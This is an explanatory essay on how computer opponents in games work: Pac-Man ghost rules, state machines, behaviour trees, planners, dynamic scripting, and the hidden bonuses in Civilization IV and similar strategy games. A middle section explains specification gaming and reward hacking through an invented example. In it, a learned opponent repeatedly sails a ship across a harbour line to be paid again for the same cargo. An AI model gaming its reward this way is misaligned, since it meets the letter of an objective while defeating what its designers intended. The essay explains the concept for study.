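# Hard computer opponents in games: difficulty, unfair advantages, exploits and what they show about AI behaviour

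## What a computer opponent is and what makes one hard

A computer opponent is the part of a game program that plays against the human, whatever method it uses. The ghosts in Pac-Man, the rival empires in a strategy game and a chess program are all computer opponents. In 1951, Christopher Strachey and Dietrich Prinz wrote checkers and chess programs for a computer at the University of Manchester. In the 1970s, arcade companies sold machines whose enemies moved in stored patterns, and Space Invaders (1978) brought such enemies to a mass audience.

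People lose to opponents from both traditions, for very different reasons. A program may win because it finds better moves, collects money faster than the rules allow, reacts within a single frame (one update of the game and its picture, about 16.7 milliseconds at 60 frames a second), or faces somebody who keeps repeating a mistake. The final score can look the same in every case, so we need to know how a program won to judge what it can do.

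### From game state to action

A computer opponent works in a loop. It receives a description of the current situation, called the game state, and selects an action. The game then updates the state in response. In chess, the state is the position on the board and the action is a legal move. In a real-time game such as StarCraft, the loop runs many times a second, and play continues while the program computes.

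A program can receive the same game state in several forms. *Artificial Intelligence and Games* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2025) gives the example of a racing game, where the program might receive the view through the windscreen, an overhead picture of the track, a list of every car's position and velocity, or the angles and distances to the other cars and the track edges. A human player usually gets the windscreen view and has to judge distances by eye, which a program given the list doesn't have to do. Programs and people can also control a game differently. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes an interface that lets a program specify an ability and its target directly, where a person needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement.

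A computer opponent needs a method for choosing its output from its input. The oldest method is the script, a set of rules that a designer writes in advance, such as "attack if the player comes within ten metres, retreat if health drops below a third". A scripted opponent follows its rules and does not learn. Hand-designed methods still dominated commercial work when Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed 17 people who create opponents and other game characters. Machine learning was being done in industrial research labs. A large part of the reason is control. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, argues that a designer must be able to adjust behaviour until it produces the intended experience, which is much harder when a learning algorithm makes the choices.

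A search program simulates possible moves before choosing one. It needs a forward model, a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The number of possible sequences grows quickly as the program looks further ahead. Yannakakis and Togelius put the number of options per turn at about 35 in chess and 350 in Go, so looking three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means about 43,000 sequences in chess and 43 million in Go. For StarCraft, they give more than a million options at each step and tens of thousands of steps, which is far too many to search exhaustively.

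The remaining method is to let the program learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A policy is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A program can learn one by imitating records of human play or by reinforcement learning, training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, or the game's own score.

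In Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a game can influence moves near the beginning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from action a in state s. After each action, it shifts that estimate towards the sum of the reward it has just received and the highest estimate for any action in the next state. At first only the winning move gains value, but over many games the value spreads back through the moves that led to the win. Only the reward drives these updates, so anything the designers wanted but left out of the reward has no effect on training.

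Many programs mix these methods. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from self-play (games against copies of itself).

### Symmetrical and asymmetrical games

In *Our Cheatin' Hearts* (Game Developer, 2009), Soren Johnson, a designer and programmer of the strategy game Civilization IV, calls a game symmetrical when the computer is trying to solve the same problems as the human. Chess, StarCraft and Civilization are symmetrical because each side starts from a comparable position and wins by the same means. In an asymmetrical game, the enemies are obstacles. Pac-Man's ghosts don't eat dots or collect points, and players don't complain that it is four against one.

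The complaint doesn't apply there because players were never led to expect equality. In a symmetrical game they are, at least implicitly. Canaan and colleagues report a common view in sport and gaming that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Extra income for a rival empire is such a circumstance, since the player takes the result as a comparison of two strategies under the same rules. Asymmetrical games can still violate players' expectations in another way. Johnson's examples are enemies in the shooter Half-Life that warp around the map to attack from the side, and guards in the stealth game Thief that instantly spot someone hiding in the shadows. He calls this bad design. It contradicts how the game has presented its world, where walls block movement and shadows hide people.

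Some games fit both kinds. Johnson (2010), in *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola*, lists the shooter Halo as symmetrical, while Yannakakis and Togelius class the series as "1.5 player", their label for a human working through a campaign against capable enemies. Halo is symmetrical in matches between equally equipped fighters, but not in the story campaign, where one soldier fights through waves of aliens.

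Asymmetrical and symmetrical games set the designer different problems. In GamesRadar's interview *CIVilized conversation with Soren Johnson*, Johnson said that what matters in asymmetrical games is whether the enemies behave like people, run away when frightened and avoid getting stuck on the scenery, not how challenging they are. In a symmetrical game the computer has to use every option the human has, and it can't handle many of them. Announcing a conference talk in 2008, Johnson said he hoped to prove that Civilization could never have a "fair" difficulty level, one at which the computer plays the same game as the human. If he is right, the computer in a game that complex may be playing a different game from the human, even though the contest is presented as symmetrical.

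### Hard, strong and playing well

Studios build opponents to entertain, while researchers mostly build game-playing agents (programs that observe their surroundings and act on them) to win. Dill says that everything in a commercial opponent should serve the player's experience, and contrasts this with the academic idea of an agent that maximises its chances of success. One designer told Jacob and colleagues that an enemy's role was to die without breaking the player's immersion. Wetzel and Anderson observe in *What You See Is Not What You Get* that many developers still aim for the "winningest" opponent they can make, although the person paying for the game has little use for an unbeatable one.

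A computer opponent is hard for a particular player if that player seldom beats it. It is strong if it beats capable opponents under stated conditions. It plays well if it makes good decisions given the information and options it had.

An opponent can have one of these properties without the others. Dill recounts that the campaign opponent in the original Warcraft created attackers until the player's defences nearly gave way, and then stopped. Those battles were hard, although the opponent made almost no strategic decisions. A good chess program that starts without its queen plays well but may lose to a club player. Skill at building strong opponents also does not carry over to building suitable ones. Two of the engineers in the study by Jacob and colleagues found it harder to make an effective opponent for a novice than for an experienced player, because a novice's opponent has to make mistakes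 that are still interesting to play against.

Strength also depends, sometimes heavily, on the test conditions. Yannakakis and Togelius compare two kinds of search program on Super Mario Bros. One used A*, an algorithm that always extends the most promising path found so far, and averaged 4,289 points. The other used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out random continuations, and its plain version averaged 3,918. A* seemed to be playing almost perfectly. But when the experimenters replaced 20% of all actions with random ones, A* fell to 1,342 points and a modified tree search scored 1,770. The ranking reversed even though the game and its scoring stayed the same.

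### Four sources of a win

An invented match shows how one result can have several causes that aren't obvious from the score. In the trading game Two Harbours, each side has ten minutes to bring cargoes into its own port. Each cargo earns 10 gold, and the side with more gold wins. Mara, a fairly good player, loses to the computer by 270 gold to 420.

Part of the gap comes from better decisions. Early on, the computer opponent built a second dock where Mara built a warship, and the dock let it bring in two more cargoes than she could have.

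The computer opponent also had **better terms**, because the program pays it 12 gold per cargo instead of 10. This is an unfair advantage, meaning something the computer opponent gets that the player can't have because of the rules or the limits of the human body. Extra money is the most visible kind. Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a human and a machine may be unequal: input, output, experience of the game, stored knowledge about it, computing power, psychological strain, and common sense about the world. Most of these tend to favour the machine, but common sense strongly favoured the human when they wrote. A person who has never seen a game can guess that they should collect coins and avoid dragons.

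A computer opponent can also benefit from **predictable errors by the other side**. Mara sent every convoy through the northern strait, where enemy raiders were waiting, and lost three cargoes. The program may have detected her habit, or its script may always station raiders there. A scripted program would lose this advantage as soon as a player varied her route. Humans exploit the same weakness in computer opponents. Johnson describes how players of Empire: Total War may stop defending their coasts once they notice that the computer cannot organise an invasion by sea. Researchers use the term exploitability for the most that a policy can lose, relative to the value of the game, to an opponent tailored against it.

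The rest of the gap comes from flaws in the scoring or the software. Two Harbours credits a cargo whenever a loaded ship crosses the harbour line. In the last minute, one of the computer's ships sailed out and back in three times with the same load and was paid each time.

The invented numbers allow a subtraction. The computer opponent brought in 32 real cargoes and 3 false ones, all at 12 gold. Without the false cargoes it has 384 gold, and at Mara's rate of pay 320. With her three lost cargoes restored, Mara has 300. Of a lead of 150 gold, 20 came from better decisions. (The split shifts a little with the order of subtraction, because the false cargoes also earned the higher rate.)

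Chance can also decide a match, and players are poor judges of it. In Puzzle Quest, where human and computer take turns matching coloured pieces, three new pieces of one colour drop into place and score at once about 2% of the time, for both sides. Johnson reports that many players took the computer's lucky drops for cheating, despite the developers' repeated denials. Playing many matches averages out luck, but not the extra pay or the faulty harbour line, which recur in every match and may look like consistent skill.

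An exploit is a repeatable way to win that relies on a flaw in the opponent, the scoring or the software. A learning program can arrive at one without anybody having planned it. Suppose the opponent in Two Harbours had learned its policy with gold as the reward. Gold from a false cargo would count as much as gold from a real one, and circling the harbour line is quicker than crossing the sea, so training would make the opponent circle more often. This pattern is called specification gaming. Its standard definition, from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues' *Specification gaming* (2020), is behaviour that meets the literal statement of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. Their everyday example is a student who earns a good homework mark by copying. When the objective is a training reward, the usual name is reward hacking, a term that *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation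 of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) traces to earlier work by Amodei and colleagues. Neither term implies that the program understood the designer's intention and chose to defy it.

The fault may be in the rule or in the code that implements it. A reply to a reader under the forum copy of DeepMind's *Specification gaming* distinguishes failures to capture the task in the stated objective from failures to implement that objective. If the designers of Two Harbours decided to reward every crossing of the line, they wrote the wrong rule. If they decided to reward each cargo only once but a bug rewards it again, the rule is right and the program does not enforce it. The ship sails the same circle in both cases, but in the first the designers have to write a rule that says what they want, and in the second they have to find the bug.

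### Why researchers study behaviour in games

This kind of analysis is easier in games than in most settings. Canaan and colleagues point to games' formal rules and often explicit rewards, which let a researcher compare what a program did with what the rules require. A computer game can also log every action and result. The experimenter can then change a real match as the subtraction changed Mara's, by equalising the pay, repairing the harbour line and substituting a less predictable player, and run it again. Researchers often use a game's built-in AI, the computer opponent that ships with it, for such tests.

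Simple games can be replayed many times quickly, which is why so much research has used games for the Atari 2600, a console with 128 bytes of memory. Modern commercial games take much longer to replay. One engineer told Jacob and colleagues that his agent could collect about five samples of play a second and needed a couple of million to learn anything meaningful, so the experiment had to run for a couple of weeks. Speeding up the game didn't solve the problem, because the simulated physics began to degrade.

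Researchers learned much of what they know about unintended solutions by accident, while working on something else. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects such cases from papers, interviews and blog posts across several branches of AI, and checks their historical accuracy. A collection like this is good evidence that a behaviour occurs and of how it came about. It cannot show how often the behaviour occurs, because people tend to record only the surprising runs.

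Even a win on equal terms shows less about a program's abilities than spectators tend to assume. Canaan and colleagues argue that no game can fairly test whether a machine has human-level intelligence, and they repeat the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that people infer general competence from performance on a single task. A person who beats everybody at Go can also play on a board of a different size or lose on purpose when asked, but most game-playing programs at the time could do neither without further training.

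## How scripted opponents choose their moves and how players learn to predict them

The ghosts in Pac-Man (Namco, 1980) show that a simple script can trouble a human player. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze to eat 244 dots while four ghosts, Blinky, Pinky, Inky and Clyde, try to catch him. Pittman (2015), in *The Pac-Man Dossier*, worked out the ghosts' rules from the arcade machine's program code and checked them in play.

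### The Pac-Man ghosts

The game divides the screen into a grid of tiles, 28 across and 36 down. Each ghost has a target tile, and all four use the same method to reach it. One tile before an intersection, the program rules out any direction blocked by a wall, as well as the way the ghost came, since ghosts don't turn back of their own accord. For each remaining direction, it measures the straight-line distance to the target from the first tile beyond the intersection. The ghost takes the direction with the shortest distance. If there is a tie, the order of preference is up, left, down, right.

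The ghosts' targets depend on their current mode. In scatter mode, each ghost heads for a fixed tile just outside the maze, near its own corner, and circles the corner because it can never reach the tile. In chase mode, the target usually depends on where Pac-Man is. On the first level, the ghosts scatter for 7 seconds and chase for 20, then do the same again. They then scatter for 5 seconds, chase for 20, scatter for another 5, and chase permanently. According to Mental Floss' *Up Your Pac-Man Game by Learning the Different Strategies of Each Ghost*, the designer, Toru Iwatani, alternated the modes because constant pressure would have been stressful and perhaps not much fun. The ghosts reverse direction whenever the mode changes, so an attentive player can see when a break begins.

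Suppose we number the tiles by column and row from the top left. Pac-Man is at (10,20) facing left, Blinky is at (12,24) and Clyde is at (18,20).

| Ghost | Target in chase mode | Target in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Blinky | Pac-Man's tile | (10,20) |
| Pinky | Four tiles ahead of Pac-Man | (6,20) |
| Inky | Draw a line from Blinky to the tile two ahead of Pac-Man, then double its length | (4,16) |
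| Clyde | Pac-Man's tile from eight or more tiles away, otherwise Clyde's own corner | (10,20) |

The tile two ahead of Pac-Man is (8,20), which is four columns left of Blinky and four rows up. Repeating that step from (8,20) gives Inky's target, (4,16). Clyde is exactly eight tiles from Pac-Man, so one more step towards him would send it back to its corner.

Each ghost follows its own rule, with no shared plan, but on screen they look like a team. Blinky follows Pac-Man from behind, Pinky heads for the space in front, and Inky's target lies on the far side of Pac-Man from Blinky. Only Inky's rule uses another ghost's position, and only to calculate a target. When Blinky gets closer to Pac-Man, Inky's target does too, so the two seem to close in together.

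The rules also make the ghosts easy to mislead. For example, if Pinky comes down to the intersection at (9,17), it can go left or down. When its target is at (6,20), the tiles beyond the two exits are equally far from it, about 3.6 tiles. The rules prefer left to down in a tie, so Pinky turns left, although the way down leads straight to Pac-Man. If Pac-Man had been facing right, the target would have been (14,20) and Pinky would have gone down. Players discovered that they could mislead ghosts long before anyone published the rules. They shook the joystick to make a pursuing ghost turn off, a trick they called head faking. Pittman shows that one quick reversal towards Pinky, just before it picks an exit, is enough.

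A programming error also affects where the ghosts aim, adding an unintended shift to the left when Pac-Man faces up. For example, with Pac-Man at (9,20) facing up, Pinky should aim at (9,16) but aims at (5,16).

Most high scorers at Pac-Man memorise routes, known as patterns, that clear a level safely. A pattern works because the same inputs produce the same game, including the ghosts' random-looking moves. When Pac-Man eats one of the four large dots on an early level, the ghosts turn blue and wander for a few seconds, during which he can eat them. The program picks their turns with a random number generator, but it restarts the generator from the same value at every new level and after every lost life. The levels after the 21st are identical until a bug ruins the 256th, so a player can use one pattern for hours.

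Patterns break easily because a late turn can put Pac-Man in the wrong tile, and the ghosts then make different choices. Pittman notes that players who rely on patterns often have no idea how to avoid the ghosts once this happens. Billy Mitchell got the first perfect score (3,333,360 points) in 1999 without using memorised routes. He knew how each ghost behaves, which helps from any position.

Later levels are harder, but the ghosts choose their moves by almost the same rules. They travel at 75% of full speed on the first level, against Pac-Man's 80%, and at 95% from level 21, against his 90%. The scatter periods get shorter, and by level 19 the ghosts no longer turn blue. The one change in targeting comes near the end of each level, when Blinky speeds up and keeps chasing through the scatter periods. On later levels, he starts doing this with more dots left. The machine's "hard" setting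 only skips five of the easier levels.

### State machines, behaviour trees and planners

The ghosts' modes form a finite-state machine, a list of states with rules for switching between them. Only one state is active at a time. A guard in a stealth game might have the states patrol, chase and search. The guard switches to chase when it sees the player, to search when it loses sight of the player, and back to patrol after ten seconds without success. Compared with a plain list of rules, a state machine lets a character respond to the same event differently at different times. A noise could send a patrolling guard to investigate but have no effect on one that is already chasing. A player who learns the rules can hide, wait ten seconds and walk past the guard.

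A script can also be a stored sequence of moves, as in Street Fighter II, but games with many kinds of behaviour need some way to organise them. State machines become hard to manage as they grow. Three states allow 6 switches between them and twenty allow 380, and a designer has to decide which should exist. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) gives an example from Monolith's shooter No One Lives Forever 2. Late in development, the team decided that characters should turn on the lights when they entered a dark room. The programmers had to work out where to insert the new behaviour in every state machine in the game.

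A behaviour tree puts the choices in a hierarchy. The upper parts of the tree select a general activity, such as fighting or searching, and the ends of the branches carry out particular actions. Isla (2005), in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, describes a tree with about 50 behaviours for the shooter Halo 2. Most choices in it use a priority list. Here is a simplified version of one of his examples, for a soldier on the player's side:

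1. If the player is in a vehicle, get in too.
2. If there is an enemy, fight.
3. If there is a vehicle nearby, get in.

The program runs the first entry that applies and keeps checking the list, so a higher entry can interrupt a lower one. A soldier in a gunfight ignores an empty vehicle, but stops fighting and climbs aboard when the player drives up. Isla's team preferred yes-or-no conditions to numerical scores because it was almost impossible to adjust the scores of twenty competing behaviours to get a particular order. Designers can also vary a character by adding branches, such as the many extra reasons to retreat that they gave the cowardly aliens called grunts.

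The order of the list makes the soldier predictable, as Isla intended. He writes that a player should be able to explain and predict what a character does. His example is a grunt that runs away when the player draws an energy sword, then turns and fights when cornered. A designer whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed similarly said that players must be able to anticipate enemies to take evasive action. Studios often give characters spoken lines, known as barks, to make their behaviour easier to understand and predict, and some use barks to make simple decision-making seem more complex.

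With a planner, the designer supplies goals and actions, and the program works out the sequence of actions. Orkin's team at Monolith built one for F.E.A.R., a shooter released in 2005. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before a character can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Suppose a soldier has the goal of killing the player, but his gun is empty. The attack action has the right effect but requires a loaded gun. The reload action produces a loaded gun, so the planner puts reload before attack.

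Each action also has a number called a cost, and the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total. It uses A*, the search algorithm from the Super Mario comparison, but searches through situations instead of places. In an invented example, reloading has a cost of 1, shooting 2, running up to the player 4 and punching 1. Reloading and shooting adds up to 3, while running up and punching adds up to 5, so the soldier reloads and shoots. If the soldier has no ammunition left, it can't reload, so it runs up and punches.

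Orkin describes three characters that had the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy, and differed only in the list of actions the designers gave them. A soldier patrolled on foot and opened fire on seeing the player. An assassin moved around invisibly, clung to a wall and then jumped down to attack with its fists. A rat patrolled but never attacked, because none of its actions could kill anybody.

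A planner can also recover when a plan fails. In another of Orkin's examples, a soldier tries to come through a door while the player holds it shut. The program records that the door won't open and makes a new plan, and the soldier kicks the door. When that fails too, the soldier dives through a window. Programmers had to write each action, but they didn't write a rule for the sequence.

Players of F.E.A.R. thought the enemy soldiers coordinated more than they did. The game had simple squad orders, such as one soldier firing while the others moved to cover, but no code for flanking. If the nearest free cover lay beyond a wall, a soldier sometimes reached it by a back route and came out at the player's side. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, and the enemies the player met later seemed to be those reinforcements, though the game had no way to send any. One player was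 impressed that the soldiers gave each other orders and obeyed them, but the program selected the spoken lines after it had selected the soldiers' actions. As with the ghosts, players mistook the result of several simple rules for a shared intention.

Orkin (2003) argued in *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* that characters who make their own plans would be less repetitive and predictable. That is plausible for the order of their actions, which changes with the surroundings. But a planner with fixed goals, actions and costs produces the same plan in the same situation, unless someone adds randomness. A player can still learn that soldiers in F.E.A.R. go for the nearest cover, and watch the places where they will come out. Orkin says that older methods could have produced any single behaviour in the game, and that the planner made it manageable to combine so many.

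### Where scripts fail

*Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting* (Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues, 2006) describes two weaknesses of scripts. Long, complex scripts are likely to contain holes, which players find and use to beat supposedly tough opponents. Scripts also don't change, so they can't respond to tactics their writers didn't foresee or adjust to the player's skill.

Pac-Man's rules for releasing ghosts from the pen in the middle of the maze are each sensible, but together they create a loophole. After Pac-Man loses a life, the program counts the dots he eats. It releases Pinky at 7 and Inky at 17, and at 32 the counter switches off if Clyde is still inside. A separate timer forces a ghost out if Pac-Man goes a few seconds without eating. A player can stop eating before the count reaches 32, wait until the timer forces Clyde out, and then carry on past 32 dots. The counter keeps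 running because Clyde is no longer inside. If Pac-Man then eats Pinky, Inky and Clyde, they return to the pen, but the count has already passed the numbers that would release them. They stay there as long as Pac-Man eats a dot every few seconds.

Scripts also fail when designers reuse them somewhere new. One engineer told Jacob and colleagues about a huge monster that his studio put on a map built for small creatures. Players hid where it couldn't reach them, and the monster stood there. The studio wrote extra rules that made it back away to lure the players out, but this fixed only the one case somebody had noticed.

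### Dynamic scripting

Spronck and colleagues wanted the computer opponent to make such repairs itself during play. Their method, dynamic scripting, builds a new script for each fight from a "rulebase" of hand-written rules. A typical rule is "if my health is below 50%, try to heal myself". In their main experiments, a fighter's script contained 5 rules from a rulebase of 20, and a wizard's contained 10 from a rulebase of 50.

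Every rule has a weight, which starts at 100. The program draws rules at random, and the chance of drawing a rule is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The designer sets priorities that determine the order of the rules in the script. After the fight, each character gets a fitness score between 0 and 1. The team's result and the character's own survival count for 30% each, and the team's health and the damage to the enemy count for 20% each.

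The score then changes the weights of the rules that the character actually used. Nothing changes at a score of 0.3. Above that, the increase is

100 × (score − 0.3) / 0.7

and below it, the decrease is

70 × (0.3 − score) / 0.3

with both rounded down. The program then adjusts the other rules to keep the total constant. Suppose a fighter used four rules and scored 0.58. Each of the four gains 40 and goes up to 140, while the other sixteen drop to 90. The total stays at 2,000, and the chance of drawing one of the four first next time rises from 5% to 7%. All four gain equally, even if one of them did nothing to help.

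Spronck and colleagues tested this in a simulated role-playing game modelled on Baldur's Gate. A learning team of two fighters and two wizards fought a similar team that did not learn. The opposing team used one of four basic tactics or one of three mixtures. In the "consecutive" mixture, it kept a tactic until it lost, then switched to the next. The researchers considered this closest to how many people play.

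The experiments measured how many fights the learning team needed to get ahead. After each fight, they compared the two teams' average fitness over the last ten fights. The "turning point" is the fight from which the learning team's average stayed higher for at least ten fights in a row. It can't be lower than 10. The table gives average turning points from 100 runs per tactic for dynamic scripting and 50 for Monte-Carlo control, a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps an average score for every action in every situation. The second column shows how often the team won when it drew rules at random without learning.

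| Opponent's tactic | Wins in 100 fights without learning | Turning point, dynamic scripting | Turning point, Monte-Carlo control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 21 | 53 | 97 |
| Disabling | 67 | 13 | 13 |
| Cursing | 32 | 44 | 114 |
| Defensive | 36 | 24 | 55 |
| Random for each team | 39 | 51 | 122 |
| Random for each character | 42 | 41 | 84 |
| Consecutive | 33 | 52 | 189 |

Dynamic scripting learned faster against every tactic except "disabling", which random rules already beat two times out of three. Monte-Carlo control struggled most when the opponent kept switching tactics, because its averages included every earlier fight and became slower to change. A simple version of Q-learning needed thousands of fights before it began to learn effective behaviour. Dynamic scripting had an advantage, however, because people had already written sensible rules for it, including the conditions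 for using each one. When the researchers also gave the better rules higher starting weights, the average turning points fell to between 10 and 17, but the researchers had chosen those rules based on their results against the same tactics.

The learning team didn't always stay far ahead once it had taken the lead. In a separate test of 150 fights, it won 61 of the last 100 against the offensive tactic but only 51 against the consecutive one. The method keeps changing weights after it has found a good script, so it can lose what it has learned.

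Dynamic scripting can learn bad rules from lucky wins. *Enhancing the Performance of Dynamic Scripting in Computer Games*, by Spronck, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Postma, reports that an earlier version had a median turning point of 35 fights against the cursing tactic, but took 1,767 in the worst run. A few lucky wins had led it to reward bad rules, and the penalties were too small to correct this quickly. Raising the maximum penalty from 30 to 70 cut the worst result against the consecutive tactic from 716 fights to 336, which is still far more than most players would have with one kind of enemy.

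The researchers also tried the method in a commercial role-playing game, Neverwinter Nights, against the game's built-in AI. The average turning point was 21 against one version of that AI and 35 against a later, improved one. They attributed the quick results to the AI's general design. Because it had to work for any character a user might create, it was seldom the best choice for a particular team, and many different tactics could beat it.

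To match the player's level, the researchers stopped the program from using any rule whose weight is above a limit. The limit drops each time the program wins and rises each time it loses, so a program that wins too often loses access to its best rules. In Neverwinter Nights, this reduced the learning team's wins from an average of 79 in 100 to 50. The program still keeps its record of which rules work best, even when it can't use them.

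Dynamic scripting can only use actions that someone has written a rule for, but it can combine them in surprising ways. In one case, a wizard spent the first round summoning creatures and neglected its own defence. The wizard usually died, but the creatures distracted the enemy while its three companions prepared a decisive attack. If a player finds a tactic that none of the rules can counter, changing the rules' weights won't help. Monte-Carlo control can at least pair actions with situations in ways that the designers didn't foresee. Spronck and colleagues also accept that dynamic scripting may do badly against experts who know a nearly unbeatable tactic, since there are then few good scripts to find.

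None of these experiments involved human players, because the researchers needed more fights than people could reasonably play. The consecutive tactic imitates a person who changes approach after losing, but it chooses among only four tactics, while a person can also invent new ones. Spronck and colleagues expected studios to keep distrusting opponents that learn during play, so they suggested using the method before release instead. Testers would play against it, and designers could study the scripts that beat them to see where the game's own opponents could improve.

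## Extra resources and hidden information in strategy games

Studios seldom let computer opponents learn during play, and writing better rules by hand is slow. So on a strategy game's harder levels, the opponent usually makes the same decisions but gets cheaper armies, extra income or a view of things the player can't see.

### Why designers change the terms

The Civilization series shows why better decisions are so hard to program. Each side builds an empire over several thousand years. On every turn it moves its units, chooses what its cities will build, picks a technology to research and negotiates with its rivals. In Civilization IV, a unit can usually stay put or move to one of eight neighbouring squares, which gives it nine options. Ten units therefore have 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of moves in one turn, not counting other decisions.

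The program also has to be quick, because all the computer opponents take their turns while the human waits. If there are seven of them and the wait is ten seconds, each has about 1.4 seconds to run a whole empire, while the human can think for as long as they like. Soren Johnson notes in his 2009 column for Game Developer that the makers of a turn-based game can't rely on the natural limits that real-time play places on a human.

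Programming a computer opponent to play better also takes more work than giving it a discount, which is a single number in a file. In his 2010 column, Johnson says that computer opponents are notoriously poor at trust and betrayal, long-term investments, wars on several fronts and avoiding traps that any human would notice. Even an invasion by sea needs soldiers, transport ships and escorts ready in the same place at the same time. Programmers have to write and test code for each such plan, and revise it whenever the designers change the rules.

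Designers can also change the game to suit the program. In the strategy game Rise of Nations, soldiers who reach the shore become boats, then become soldiers again on the other side, so nobody has to build or escort transports. Johnson thinks this made the game somewhat less realistic but kept its water maps interesting for experienced players. In the original Civilization, Sid Meier instead gave nuclear weapons only to human players, because he thought they came so late in the game that using them was just a bit of crazy fun.

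Johnson points out that extra resources can't make up for an ability the computer lacks. The computer in Empire: Total War can't organise a landing however many ships it gets, so players can keep leaving their coasts undefended.

### The bonuses in Civilization IV

Civilization IV (2005) keeps its difficulty settings in a data file that players can read and edit. The table shows four of the nine levels, using values from the Civilization Modding Wiki's *Civ4HandicapInfo*. Chieftain is one of the easiest and Deity is the hardest. The percentages show how much the computer spends relative to the standard amount, so a lower number helps it.

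| Setting for the computer opponents | Chieftain | Noble | Monarch | Deity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ordinary units | 160% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Cost of ordinary buildings | 160% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Food a city needs to grow | 160% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Cost of supporting units | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Further cut in each new era | 0 | 0 | 2% | 5% |
| Extra defensive units at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
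| Extra workers at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extra speed of workers | 0 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

When a unit takes 60% of the normal production, the same production makes two-thirds more soldiers. The discount also grows as the game goes on. Five eras after the start, the further cut on Deity is 25%, so a unit takes 45% of the normal production if the game applies the cuts one after the other, or 35% if it adds them together.

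It is less clear whether the computer gets a discount on research. The file makes technologies more expensive at higher levels, from 60% of the standard price on Chieftain to 130% on Deity, and the wiki says such settings apply to every civilization unless it specifies otherwise. The wiki doesn't list research among the costs that fall with each era. Yet Sinitsky's *How to win in Civilization IV* lists research among the computer's discounts, and many players believe the same. The computer can certainly start with free technologies, such as archery on Monarch. Cheaper buildings and lower upkeep also leave it with more to spend on research.

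The first Civilization (1991) had an explicit research bonus that depended on the difficulty level. Each advance required more research than the last, and the Civilization Wiki gives the increases. On Chieftain, the easiest level, the requirement rose by 14 points per advance for the computer and 6 for the player. On Emperor, the hardest, it rose by 10 for the computer and 14 for the player.

Sinitsky describes Noble as the level where computer and human play under the same conditions. The main prices are the same for both, but the file still gives the computer smaller advantages. It pays half price to upgrade its units, and the barbarians who raid both sides have a 25% penalty when they fight the computer, compared with 10% when they fight the human. These advantages fit Johnson's claim that Civilization could never have a fair level. A program that handles upgrades and barbarians badly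 would fall behind under identical rules, so somebody has to decide how much help makes the game feel even.

### Which cheats players accept

Johnson set out to prove that claim in "Playing to Lose", a talk at the 2008 Game Developers Conference. In a summary published before the talk, Johnson (2008) distinguished "good" AI, an opponent that tries to win, from "fun" AI, an extension of the game's design that puts up a fight a competent player can expect to win. The campaign opponent in the original StarCraft was clearly a fun AI, since Blizzard designed it to lose while entertaining the player, according to the StarCraft Wiki.

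Johnson later rebuilt a video of the talk from the slides and the sound recording. On the video's page, *Playing to Lose*, he places Civilization somewhere between the two kinds, which he says makes its opponents tricky to write. They compete with the player for the same victory, but they also have to be believable neighbours. One result, mentioned in a viewer's comment on the page, is that Johnson would not let the computer take a technology in exchange for peace and then invade on the next turn, as a human can.

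His 2009 column explains which advantages players tolerated. The discounts never made them very angry, because the effect was too small to notice on any one turn, and players who looked into the details usually understood why the computer needed help. They resented sudden gifts. In the first Civilization, the computer could create free units in parts of the map the player couldn't see. It also sometimes received a complete Wonder, a building that only one civilization can own, when the player had spent many turns working on the same one. Players could accept losing a Wonder to an opponent with steady bonuses, but not to one that was simply given it. In Civilization IV, the computer gets no discount on Wonders, even on Deity.

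Players also complained about behaviour that broke no rules. In the first game, every computer civilization would declare war on a human who was in the lead by 1900 AD. Johnson says most players would have done the same to a human leader, but they felt that the computer was ganging up on them. For Civilization III, the team made sure that the program ignored whether a rival was human when it conducted diplomacy. But the computer civilizations sold technologies to poor neighbours for whatever gold they had, as a sensible human would, so they all stayed at about the same level, and players again thought they were colluding. In Civilization IV, the team limited trade between computer civilizations, which made them weaker but the game seem fairer.

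Johnson relies on his experience of players' reactions over several games and gives no survey. The makers of Warzone 2100, a free strategy game, seem to have met the same reaction. Warzone's *Difficulty Levels*, a page on the developers' wiki, says that opponents on the "Insane" setting produce twice as much oil, the resource that pays for everything. Warzone's *AI Cheating* warns much more strongly about another advantage, which lets the program complete a piece of research instantly and for free. It calls this "massively controversial and often despised" and recommends it only for Insane. The extra oil may well matter more over a whole match, but it arrives gradually.

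People in the industry have disagreed about whether to tell players about the computer's hidden advantages. A Los Angeles Times interview about game AI gives the programmer's rule as "Cheat as long as you can't get caught" and uses the extra resources in Age of Empires as an example. Johnson considers some hidden bonuses necessary, but he calls transparency the antidote to suspicion. Players of Puzzle Quest mistook the computer's lucky drops for cheating, so he suggested giving lucky drops only to the human and compensating the computer with stronger equipment that the player could see. Players would then trust the game more, even though its rules would be less equal.

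### Hidden information and StarCraft II's Cheater levels

Most strategy games cover unexplored or unwatched parts of the map with "fog of war", so a player has to send scouts to find out what the enemy is building. The game program holds the position of every unit on both sides, so letting the computer opponent use this information takes almost no work. A fair opponent needs extra code to record what its scouts saw, judge how old the information is and guess the rest.

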